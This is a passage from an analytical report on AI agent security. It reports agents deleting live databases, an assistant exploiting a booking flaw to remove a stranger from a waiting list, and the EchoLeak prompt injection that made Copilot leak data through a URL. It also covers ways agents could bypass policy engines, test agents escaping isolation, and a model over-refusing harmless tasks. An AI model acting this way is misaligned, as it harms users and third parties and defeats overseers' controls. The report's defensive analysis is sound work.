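Later results are better. Anthropic reports that when Apollo Research, a British safety company, attacked the check with synthetic cases, it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automatic check. Users were not randomly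 assigned to the two modes, and a model graded the harm, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

The check would have had a fair chance of stopping the PocketOS agent early, because the check's standard rules forbid searching for usable credentials. Whether it would have blocked the deletion itself is harder to judge. The request named the volume only by an identification code, and the check does not receive the results of earlier commands, which might have shown whether the volume was live. It might still have blocked the deletion, since nobody had asked for one.

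Some developers remove dangerous commands or block AI agents from running them. Prisma, which makes database software, removed the database reset command from its latest version, so an agent can no longer click through a warning and run it. In Railway's command-line program, the command that deletes a stored file won't run for an AI agent. Each limit applies only to its own program. An agent with the database password can send a deletion without Prisma, and one that can log in to a Railway server could probably delete the file with an ordinary system command. A block in the database or the hosting service applies to every program that might make the request.

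### Backups the agent cannot reach

Delayed deletion is the simplest form of recovery. Railway now keeps a deleted volume for 48 hours, however the deletion was requested, and also delays deleting its backups. With that delay, PocketOS could have undone its loss in minutes. The delay helps only if someone notices in time, and it doesn't apply when an agent deletes every customer record from a database, because the volume itself remains. Replit likewise treats recovering a removed database, which is possible for seven days, as separate from restoring deleted rows.

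An organisation needs backups to recover from those losses, and it can still lose whatever has changed since the last backup. A shop that copies its orders every night loses at most a day of them. As far as Crane could tell at the time, PocketOS had lost three months of data.

A backup limits the damage only if the agent cannot delete it too. Crane's agent found a token that could delete the volume, and deleting the volume also made the backups unavailable to Crane. The data survived because the token could not destroy every copy. An organisation can check whether any credential its agent might find could delete or overwrite its backups, or shorten how long the system keeps them.

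The speed of recovery matters too. Crane got the data back later, but only after he had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible and his customers had worked through a Saturday without their records. A team that has practised a restoration knows how long it takes and does not have to ask the agent whether it will work.

Restoring a full snapshot can also destroy good data. Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* describes snapshots that include code, files and connected databases. Rolling back to one discards every later change, including legitimate ones.

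### An agent on someone else's system

Lemkin and Crane could at least choose their suppliers and restrict their own systems, but someone whose agent uses another company's website has much less control. In August 2026, an Australian man's AI assistant was trying to book him into a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found a security flaw and used it to book classes months beyond the gym's normal limit. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The booking system let one customer cancel another's place, and the agent removed a stranger from the list.

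The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) notes that the user had not explicitly approved that step and that the agent could not reverse it. The harm was small, but the same flaw in a hospital's appointment system could cause a patient to miss an operation.

The case complicates the first step of a worst-case ranking, which is to list what each component can change. This agent had permission to manage one member's bookings, but it could cancel anyone's because the gym's software did not check whose booking it was. A list of permissions describes an agent's real access only if the system it connects to enforces them.

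The agency advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but that would not have helped here because booking a gym class is already low-risk. It also advises having a person approve actions that affect third parties, which would have worked only if the approval request had been specific. Most people would agree to "move me up the waiting list", but far fewer would agree to "remove another customer from it". The gym could prevent this more dependably by having its server allow only the person who made a booking to cancel it.

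## EchoLeak: how a data source can trigger a harmful action

Lemkin's and Crane's agents deleted data without an attacker's help. An agent can also do harm because it reads something a stranger wrote, even if the component that stores the text cannot change anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes such a flaw, which the research group Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. One email from outside a company could make Copilot leak the company's private data without anyone clicking on anything.

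### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one continuous text. Willison (2025) explains that the model cannot take account of where each part of that text came from. Prompt injection works because anyone who can get text in front of the model can try to give it instructions. An attacker may type these instructions directly or, in indirect prompt injection, put them in something the agent reads while working for someone else.

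The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters a database command where a program expects ordinary data. Programmers can stop many such attacks by checking that the entry fits a fixed format, such as a date. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that ordinary language has no fixed format to check against.

The wording alone often doesn't show whether a sentence is an attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the line "Send the completed report to the address below." If a user asks for a summary, that line is part of the content, and an agent that obeys it has fallen for an injection. But the line is a legitimate command if the user asks the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

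### How the leak worked

To answer an employee's question, Copilot searches the email and files that the employee can open and gives the results to the model. In Aim Labs' demonstration, an outsider sent the employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, the search returned the outsider's email along with internal material. The model followed the instructions and put private data into a web address in its answer. The program that displayed the answer automatically contacted that address, which delivered the data to the outsider.

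| Component | Normal job | Part in the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Receives email from anyone | Took in the outsider's text |
| Employee's files and messages | Supply facts for answers | Held the private data |
| Model | Writes the answer | Copied private data into a web address |
| Program that displays the answer | Shows text and other content | Sent the data out |

Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email on its own. Someone who ranked it by its tools would have seen an assistant that reads and answers, with no obvious write path. But data could leave through the display program, which few people would think to list as a component.

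All three of Microsoft's defences failed. A filter for malicious instructions missed the email, a filter for outside links missed some of them, and the list of approved sites included a Microsoft service that could forward requests to other sites. Anthropic's Cowork similarly leaked files through an approved connection.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to install anything. Both published the details on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates it critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10.

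There is no sign that anyone used the flaw against a real company, and a US government assessment in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists exploitation as "none". Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a live AI product. Willison considers it less novel because he had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now strips certain links and images from outside email before the model reads it, and it reportedly lets organisations restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Stripping links blocks one way for private data to leak. Excluding outside messages keeps the stranger's text away from the private data, but Copilot then can't use a supplier's email to answer a question about a delivery.

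### From a ticket to a refund

EchoLeak shows how far the worst case of a data source can extend:

**worst case of a data source = worst action of anything its text can reach, directly or through other components**

An organisation can find that action with taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through a system. The organisation marks the data as tainted where it enters, then marks everything that depends on that data, and notes each place where tainted data reaches a sensitive action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) dates the idea to Denning's 1976 work on controlling how information flows between parts of a computer system.

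In the shop with the customer-support agent, the tickets look harmless because the agent can only read them. The trace runs like this:

1. A stranger submits a ticket. Anyone can write one, so its text is tainted.
2. The software adds the ticket to the block of text that the model reads, so everything the model writes from then on is tainted.
3. The model requests a refund. The order number and the amount are both tainted, because the ticket could have influenced either.
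4. The software passes the request to the refund tool. At this boundary, tainted data reaches an action that moves money.
5. The agent saves a note about the case. The note is tainted too, and so is any later session that reads it.

The ticket inbox therefore shares the refund tool's worst case, which is $10,000 with the $50 cap and $800,000 without it. It also shares the worst cases of the email tool and the code environment if the agent can use them after reading a ticket.

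Software can do this tracing while an agent runs. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted and the other whether it is confidential. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label on each count:

- trusted + untrusted = untrusted
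- public + confidential = confidential

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to an outsider. Once that email is in the block of text, the whole block is untrusted, and fixed rules outside the model prevent the agent from sending anything to an external address. The software can apply these rules without recognising the attack, because they depend only on whether part of the text came from an untrusted source.

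But labels can get lost. Chang and colleagues describe a malicious rule that an agent stores in its memory and later reads back as trusted guidance. To prevent this, the shop would have to save a label with each note in the agent's memory. Labels also don't help if they give a source more trust than it deserves, as when an employee sends the malicious email.

### The confused deputy

In May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In one of its scenarios, an agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To save time, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses,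 and through it uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent.

The agencies call this a "confused deputy," a program with authority that acts for someone who lacks it. In a simpler scenario of theirs, an agent that installs security updates can write to any file on the company's computers. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the employee does not.

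EchoLeak fits the same description. The outsider had no account with the company, but Copilot could read whatever the employee could read. In the shop, a ticket's author can't issue refunds, but the agent can, and the payment system receives only a valid request from the agent.

Ranking tools by their own permissions would miss the risk in the purchasing scenario. Suppose the low-risk tool looks up delivery dates. It can't pay anyone, but the model reads its output before deciding what to pay, so the worst it can cause is a harmful payment. The organisation should therefore either check the output strictly, for example by accepting only a date, or keep it away from payment decisions.

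The payment system can also check whom the agent is acting for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends that every access request establish who is acting, on whose behalf and for what purpose. In the shop, the refund tool could get the customer's identity from the login system rather than the model, and refuse to refund anyone else's order. The agencies add that software should repeat such checks on every request. In their support-ticket scenario, an agent relies on permissions it received at start-up, and an attacker uses them to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

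### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The agencies also advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out the agents that draft source-of-wealth reports at Bank of Singapore, and probably Dayos's agent for changing company accounts, even though an engineer approves each change. It would also rule out any assistant that reads confidential email.

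Such caution makes sense because organisations misjudge which tasks are low-risk. In EchoLeak, private files could be exposed when a user asked a question about their own email, a task that seems safe. An organisation that can't trace where untrusted text goes has no sound basis for putting an agent in a higher tier.

But the rest of the guidance is less strict than that sentence. It recommends increasing an agent's access and independence in phases. For moderate stakes it suggests approval by several agents, and for high stakes it adds approval by a person. Those recommendations would have little purpose if organisations never gave agents anything risky to do.

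OpenAI's tiered approach allows more. It is based on an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious result the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. An agent that drafts a contract for a lawyer to sign has a smaller maximum effect than one that signs it. OpenAI sells agents and benefits when companies use them widely, but its measure is more useful than the name of the task because it depends on what the agent can reach.

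Tiers are therefore the better system for an organisation that has traced its agents' routes and enforces limits on them in software. For other organisations, the agencies' rule is a sensible default. But "low-risk" has to describe the agent's access, because an attacker can use an agent with a harmless task and broad permissions as a confused deputy.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test than a full trace. It names three properties:

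- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Meta says that until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session. An agent that needs all three should work only with a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, but its rule is broader because property C also covers actions such as payments.

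Copilot had all three properties. So does the shop's agent, which reads strangers' tickets, looks up customer records, and sends refunds and email. Meta's own examples each keep two:

| Properties | Example | What limits the agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details | The user confirms every booking and payment | The user confirms without reading |
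| A and C | Research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms | An isolated browser with no saved logins | The agent sends spam through other people's sites |
| B and C | Coding agent that changes a company's live systems | The agent reads only material from trusted authors | The agent deletes a database by mistake |

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram of the rule, which labels every combination of two properties "Safe". That label is too strong. The Replit agent wiped a live database even though it apparently had only B and C, since nobody has reported that a stranger's text played any part in the deletion. An agent with only A and C also sounds dangerous, because instructions on a malicious web page could lead it to delete files or spend money even if it has no private data to leak.

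Meta could fairly reply that property B covers sensitive systems as well as private data. Its example of an agent without B is one confined to a test environment. An agent that can delete important files or spend the company's money therefore has B too, and needs supervision. Meta also states that the rule addresses only the most serious results of prompt injection. The rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and it supplements least privilege.

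This answers the objection about attacks, but it makes the rule depend on what a team considers sensitive. A team might decide that an uncapped refund tool is not sensitive because it holds no personal data. Its agent could then pass the test and still lose $800,000. It is safer to rank the components first and treat everything near the top as sensitive.

The rule also falls back on human approval, which worked poorly in Anthropic's coding experiment. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning blindly. Removing a property is better where possible. For example, Meta suggests that an agent could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. That requires software that tracks what the agent has already done.

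### Filters and designs

A filter checks for malicious text before the model acts on it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) accepts that filters make attacks harder, but concludes that they can't guarantee to stop every attack. Even a good filter is weak against an attacker who can keep trying, because the small chance of a miss on each attempt adds up, as it does with Claude Code's automatic check.

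Filters lower the likelihood of an attack and leave its worst case unchanged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues want to change the worst case. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs:

| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a few preset actions and never sees the results | Trigger one of the preset actions, if it is in the request |
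| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside material | Change the details of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a limited answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside text and has no tools | Falsify the text that the second model produces |
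| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the outside data | Change the data inside the program |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query, but not the reply written afterwards |

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual-model and code designs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. When a user asks for a summary of meeting notes to be sent to a colleague, one model sees the request and the tool descriptions, but never the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has a second model with no tools summarise them, and sends the summary to the colleague. An order in the notes to email a stranger can spoil the summary, but it can't add a line to the program.

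CaMeL also records where each value came from and checks it against security policies before a tool runs. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

A fixed plan alone might not have stopped EchoLeak. The employee wanted an answer drawn from email and files, so the model that wrote the answer would still have read the outsider's text next to private data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a model without tools can still leak data through its output. Stopping that leak reliably would have required a rule outside the model, such as one that prevents the display program from contacting any address the model wrote.

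### What the designs cost

The main drawback is that some tasks go unfinished. A CaMeL agent has to plan before it sees the data, so it struggles when the data determines what to do next. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete today's to-do list, where the agent can't plan the tasks without first reading the list.

Two studies from autumn 2026 measured the loss on versions of AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues split each job among several linked agents, while Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested single agents on 15 models that anyone can download, most of them small. The task figures are for runs without an attack:

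| Model | Tasks completed, without → with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, without → with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% → 73.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% → 53.6% | 1.5% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% → 42.3% | 24.6% → 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% → 38.1% | 36.1% → 0.5% |
| 15 downloadable models (average) | 59.4% → 24.9% | 16.7% → 0.1% |

Stronger models' success rates generally fall less because they write better plans. Claude Fable 5's success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4% on the harmless tasks it did not refuse. It refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled an attack test. But on a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost about 5 percentage points and Claude Fable 5 lost 21.

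CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score on the office tasks by 13 points and brought no measurable security gain, because none of the attacks worked on the unprotected model either. Peters-Gill and colleagues advise companies against concluding from this that they no longer need such a design. The test uses prepared attacks, whereas people in a large public competition adapted their attacks to each model and found some that worked on every leading model. Chang and colleagues also found that most of the nine benchmarks they examined cover only a narrow range of attacks. A model that resists every attack in such a benchmark may therefore still be vulnerable to a determined attacker.

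CaMeL is also slow and expensive. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, it used more than three times as much text per task as an unprotected agent, partly because small models kept writing programs that failed to run. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL took ten to a hundred times as long, whereas simple filters added little delay. On a different benchmark, *ActGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL let no attacks through but completed no tasks under attack.

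Other designs, such as FIDES, lose less. FIDES hides outside text from the planning model only when that text would restrict what the agent may do next, and it can still give the model a limited answer from the hidden text, such as yes or no. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when its policies were on. With the policies off, its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by only 6.3% compared with a basic agent, but attacks worked again.

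Xu and colleagues propose CapLite for small models. Before the agent reads any outside data, CapLite fixes every action that will change something. It allows each action only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other target. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded. CapLite completed 28.1% of tasks, slightly more than CaMeL's 24.9%, and used less than a fifth as much text. CapLite does not control what the agent writes in the body of a message, so a stranger could still put false statements into an email that goes to the right person.

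These designs protect less when a single tool can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) tested an adaptation of CaMeL on agents that work through a command line and found no measurable reduction in successful attacks. The paper limits this result to its own adaptation. A plausible reason for the result is that a plan that only specifies running a command restricts the agent very little. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even an agent restricted to finding and moving files could find a secret file and move it to a public folder.

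Linking several protected agents can also let a data source trigger a harmful action again. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a group of agents that were all running CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applications. The database contained a malicious instruction, which ended up in the summary and then in the coordinator's request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. When the researchers made the agents pass instructions and outside data separately, no attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%. Splitting the shop's agent into three would therefore not protect the refund tool if the part that reads tickets could send free text to the part that pays.

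CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and documents as untrusted, but at the shop, a ticket's author is both the person asking for help and a possible attacker. If the shop treated the ticket as a trusted request, the model could write a program that pays whatever the author demands.

For customer-service agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation. The shop's model could read a ticket and choose one of four actions: report an order's status, start a refund, explain the returns policy or pass the case to staff. Ordinary software would take the customer's identity from the login and the refundable amount from the order. Someone who wrote a hostile ticket could then get at most a $50 refund on their own order, which they could probably also get by lying to an employee. But staff would have to handle every request that fits none of the four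 actions.

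## A proposal to check sequences of actions, not single ones

FIDES and CaMeL can refuse an action because of where the data behind it came from. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues more broadly that organisations should judge each action in light of everything the agent has done before it. An agent that prepares sales reports may need to read a customer database and to email people outside the company. A reviewer could reasonably approve each permission on its own, but together they let the agent send the database to a stranger.

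This proposal challenges the practice of ranking components one by one. The shop's table partly accounted for combinations, since it included the harm that customer records could cause through email. But most of its controls are fixed limits on a single tool, and they apply equally whether an agent has just read 500 customer files or has read nothing.

### The path and the policy function

Kaptein and colleagues call the steps an agent has taken on a task its execution path. Each step has a type, an input and an output. A step can be a call to the language model, a tool use, or a handover to another agent, which then has its own path. Because the model chooses the steps as it goes, the same task can produce a different path each time, and nobody can approve all the paths in advance.

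Software outside the agent, called the policy engine, therefore checks each action before it happens. It runs a set of policies, each of which is a function:

**π(A, P, s\*, Σ) = a number from 0 to 1**

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| π | The probability that the next action would break one particular rule | 0.75 |
| A | The agent's identity and registered details, such as its purpose and owner | The sales-report agent |
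| P | The path so far | It read customer records and wrote a summary |
| s\* | The action the agent proposes | Email the summary to an outside address |
| Σ | Facts the engine keeps about all the organisation's agents | Which agents have opened which data |

A policy must give the same score whenever it receives the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision later. For most rules, the engine can keep a few running values instead of the whole path, such as the number of steps and the most sensitive data the agent has accessed.

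### From scores to a risk budget

The engine combines the policies' scores into one score for the proposed step:

**v = 1 − ∏(1 − π)**

For each policy, 1 − π is the probability that the action does not break it. The symbol ∏ means the engine multiplies these probabilities, which gives the probability that the action breaks no policy. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability that it breaks at least one.

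Suppose the sales-report agent has taken five steps and now proposes to email someone outside the company. A data policy divides the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has touched, 3, by the top of the scale, 4, and returns 0.75. A length policy divides the five completed steps by a maximum of 20 and returns 0.25. The step score is:

v = 1 − (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.25) = 1 − 0.25 × 0.75 = **0.8125**

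If the agent had read only public data, the data policy would return 0 and the same email would score 0.25. The engine lets the action through, pauses it (for example, for human approval) or blocks it and ends the task, depending on thresholds the organisation chooses.

The organisation also sets a risk budget, B. The engine adds up the expected scores of all tasks at their final step and tries to keep the total below B while the agents complete as much useful work as possible. A budget of 0.1 means the organisation accepts an expected 0.1 rule-breaking tasks finishing at any moment. This quantifies residual risk, but the basic version counts all violations equally, so a leak of the whole customer database counts the same as a task that runs outside permitted hours. Kaptein and colleagues note that an organisation could add a severity weight for each kind of violation. An organisation concerned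 about the worst case would need to add these weights.

### Why access control is a special case

Ordinary access control fits the same formula. It returns 0 if the agent has permission for the proposed type of action and 1 if it doesn't. It ignores the path, the shared facts and the details of the action, so an agent with permission to read the database and permission to send email can always do one after the other. Instructions in a prompt don't fit the formula, because they only make some paths less likely.

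The division is less sharp in practice. The shop's limit of 100 refunds an hour depends on earlier actions, so it is a simple path policy. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) defines access rules for whole routes from an agent to a tool. One rule stops an untrusted agent from using a sensitive tool, either directly or through a trusted agent. The indirect case is known as the confused-deputy problem.

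### Problems with the scores

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the policies are independent. In the example, the true probability of breaking at least one rule could be anywhere from 0.75, if the two violations always occur together, to 1, if they never do. Two policies that each score the same possible leak at 0.75 would produce a combined score of 0.9375, although the danger is no greater. Ten policies that each return 0.1 would produce about 0.65. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores could block an action that no single policy would block, and they recommend running new policies without enforcing them at first.

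The scores are also not real probabilities yet. An agent that has taken five of its 20 permitted steps cannot break the limit with its sixth, so the correct probability of a violation is 0, not 0.25. Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem, because it requires many paths that people have labeled as violations or not. Labeling them takes careful work. When Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 600 records of agents' work by hand, they changed 32 of the original labels. They also show that an action can break a rule because of a fact missing from what the agent has read, so a complete path is not always enough to judge the action.

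Scoring only the final step causes a more serious error. Suppose the engine allows the outside email and the agent's last action is to file an internal note. The note sends nothing outside, so the data policy returns 0. The length policy returns 6 ÷ 20, or 0.30, which becomes the score for the whole task. This score omits the likely leak, yet it is three times a budget of 0.1 because of a harmless step count.

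If the engine had blocked the email and ended the task, the final score would have been 0.8125. Read literally, the formula therefore gives a higher score to a leak that the engine prevented than to one that happened. Kaptein and colleagues also write that blocking every task would bring the total to zero, so they may not intend blocked tasks to count towards it. An organisation could avoid the problem by recording the highest score on each path, or by keeping a separate count of violations that have already happened.

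The sample approval policy has a similar gap. It allows a high-risk agent to take an external action if a human approval appears anywhere in the path. On a literal reading, a manager's approval of an email about opening hours at step 3 would also clear an email of customer records at step 40. The policy needs to tie each approval to a particular action.

### Getting around the checkpoint

An agent that can run code may avoid the engine. It could write a program that contacts the email service directly, or a script that reads the database and uploads the contents to a website. The engine may count the script as one step, which would hide the harmful sequence inside it. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend restricting code execution or confining it to a sandbox. Path policies therefore depend on the component-level controls they are meant to improve on.

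Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents don't plan around the engine's thresholds, an assumption they consider reasonable for current agents but fragile. It looks weaker now than when they wrote in March 2026, four months before OpenAI's test agents got out of their supposed isolation.

The paper reports no experiment, so it cannot show how many leaks such an engine would stop or how much useful work it would block. Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, which is developing a policy engine that the paper uses as an illustration. Agents call this engine before each step. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a check offers no guarantee if an agent can skip the call, but they don't explain what would stop an agent from skipping the call to Kyvvu's engine.

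Related systems have been tested. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built FORGE, described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which records the events that may have influenced each action. To block what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", one of its rules stops messages to outsiders that may have been influenced by both untrusted text and sensitive data.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded about as rarely with FORGE as with information-flow control, the approach FIDES uses, but agents completed substantially more of their tasks with FORGE.

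FORGE's record of influence is more precise than a list of steps. If one agent reads a salary file and hands the next job to a second agent, Kaptein and colleagues' data policy could treat that job as sensitive even if the second agent receives nothing from the file. FORGE can track each agent's information separately. This advantage is smaller within a single agent, because anything the model has read may have influenced what it does next.

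*NOMOS* (2026) warns that hand-written checks move the bottleneck from the model to the people who maintain the checks. It converts written policies into checks automatically. These checks rely only on real tool results and users' messages, so a model cannot unlock a payment by claiming it already has approval.

### Splitting the permissions between two agents

An organisation can often remove a dangerous sequence instead of monitoring for it. It could give one agent access to the customer database but not to email, and another access to email but not to the database, so that neither could both read the records and send them out. Ordinary access control can enforce this split without a record of earlier actions, and a miscalibrated score can't undo it. A policy engine is also a single point of failure. Kaptein and colleagues recommend stopping all agents when it is unavailable, at least where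 regulators require guarantees.

The split fails if the two agents can exchange free text, as in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test with job applications. The shop could let the agent that reads records pass on only an order number and a choice of standard message. Ordinary software would then fill in the customer's address.

Some harms can occur even when each agent stays within its permissions. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a financial firm that separates its advisers and traders with an information barrier. The advisory agent is allowed to read about a pending deal, and the trading agent is allowed to read trading data. If the advisory agent opens the deal file and then asks the trading agent for help, the reply may combine information from both sides of the barrier, which would break the firm's rule.

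The firm could forbid all contact between the two agents. This would be simple and safe, but it would also block harmless requests, such as one for a public share price. A path policy can permit contact until the advisory agent opens restricted data and refuse it afterwards. To apply this policy, the engine needs the shared facts, Σ. Kyvvu's version updates them with a delay, so it may miss a violation when many agents act at once.

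Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, prove that a check limited to one agent's information cannot reliably detect such violations. In their example, a research agent records that it has fixed a bug in "Titan", and a marketing agent puts the news in an email to customers. Only the research department knows that Titan is a secret project. A check that has only the marketing agent's information cannot distinguish a secret project from a public one, so it must treat them the same way and will be wrong about one of them.

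Wu and Gong tested eight leading models in workflows where each agent knew only its own department's facts. The models broke the organisation's rules in 14% to 98% of cases. Wu and Gong propose labelling each message with its source and restrictions. The label remains even if a model rewrites "Titan bug fix" as "better stability". Before a message goes out, software sends a yes-or-no question to the department that supplied the data.

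On the paper's own set of 200 invented scenarios, this system had an F1 score of 0.95, and a filter based on prompts scored 0.85. F1 rewards catching violations and penalises false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. These figures are less impressive than they look, because 160 of the scenarios are violations and a system that blocked everything would score 0.89. The labels do seem to matter, because the score fell to 0.53 without them.

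Splitting data among agents can also fail when someone questions several of them. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes agents that each hold a table that is harmless on its own. For example, one table might match customer numbers to names and another might match them to products. If the products are medicines, a person who questions both agents can infer who is ill. To prevent this, the organisation has to track what each person has learned from all its agents or stop the tables from sharing customer numbers.

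### Scoring agents and spreading failures

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose another way to take account of links between agents. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, write mainly for financial institutions, which already keep lists of their statistical models and rank them by importance. They first give each agent a risk score:

**R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T**

**I** is impact, from 1 to 10, meaning the most harm a wrong output could do. **A** is autonomy, from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. **T** is the total weight of the agent's tools, up to a maximum of 20:

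| Type of tool | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 |
| Reads outside data | 1 |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 |
| Makes irreversible changes | 5 |

The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 go into Tier 1, the riskiest. Those from 15.2 up to 28.5 go into Tier 2, and the rest go into Tier 3. For example, an agent that executes trades, with an impact of 10, full autonomy and a tool score of 13, scores 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 13, or 35.2.

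The limit on T stops a long list of harmless tools from dominating the result. One agent in the paper with 60 tools that only read internal data stays in Tier 3, with a score of 9.2. But the limit is crude, since 40 such tools count as much as four that make irreversible payments.

The treatment of autonomy is a bigger problem. If a person approves every action, an agent with the maximum impact, 10, and four tools for irreversible payments scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20, or 14. That puts it in Tier 3, and no choice of tools could lift it higher. Tier 3 agents need only checks on their outputs, not the prompt injection tests that Tier 1 agents have to pass. The payment agent would therefore skip the test for an attack that could trigger a disastrous payment, on the assumption that the approver would catch it. MSD's levels have a similar weakness.

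Narayanan and Nagaraj then draw the agents as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. When an agent fails its tests, software blocks all the agents that depend on it, directly or through others. Each blocked agent receives 15 points for every failed agent it depends on and 5 for every blocked one. The points show staff how deeply the failure affects that agent, but they don't determine whether it is blocked.

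Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation has 17 imaginary agents and 15 arrows. When they made the trading agent fail, the software blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. They prove that this result follows directly from the blocking rule. The simulation therefore confirms that the program follows the rule, but it cannot show that the rule prevents harm.

The researchers also tested a monitor that compares an agent's written reasoning with earlier samples. The test used artificial data as the reasoning and involved no language model. The researchers had added a large change to the data for the failed agent and the six blocked ones. The monitor flagged those seven agents and none of the other ten.

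The simulation shows a drawback of the rule that the paper does not discuss. Two of the blocked agents monitor trading limits and warn staff when someone exceeds them. A bank that followed the rule could lose those warnings when its trading agent failed, so it would need alarms that do not depend on that agent.

The graph is useful for tracing a known failure, but it would not detect the breach of the information barrier. The advisory and trading agents could both pass their tests, so there would be no failure to trace.

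### When no single organisation controls every agent

A shared record or a graph works best when one organisation can observe and stop every agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, examine what changes when it cannot. Their three governance tiers depend on who can enforce rules, unlike Dayos's tiers, which depend on possible harm:

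| Governance tier | Who sets common rules | What an organisation can control |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation, which governs every agent | All permissions, records and links between agents |
| Federated | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform they join | Its own agents; the rest depends on the shared rules |
| Open | Nobody | Its own agents, which should treat all others as untrusted |

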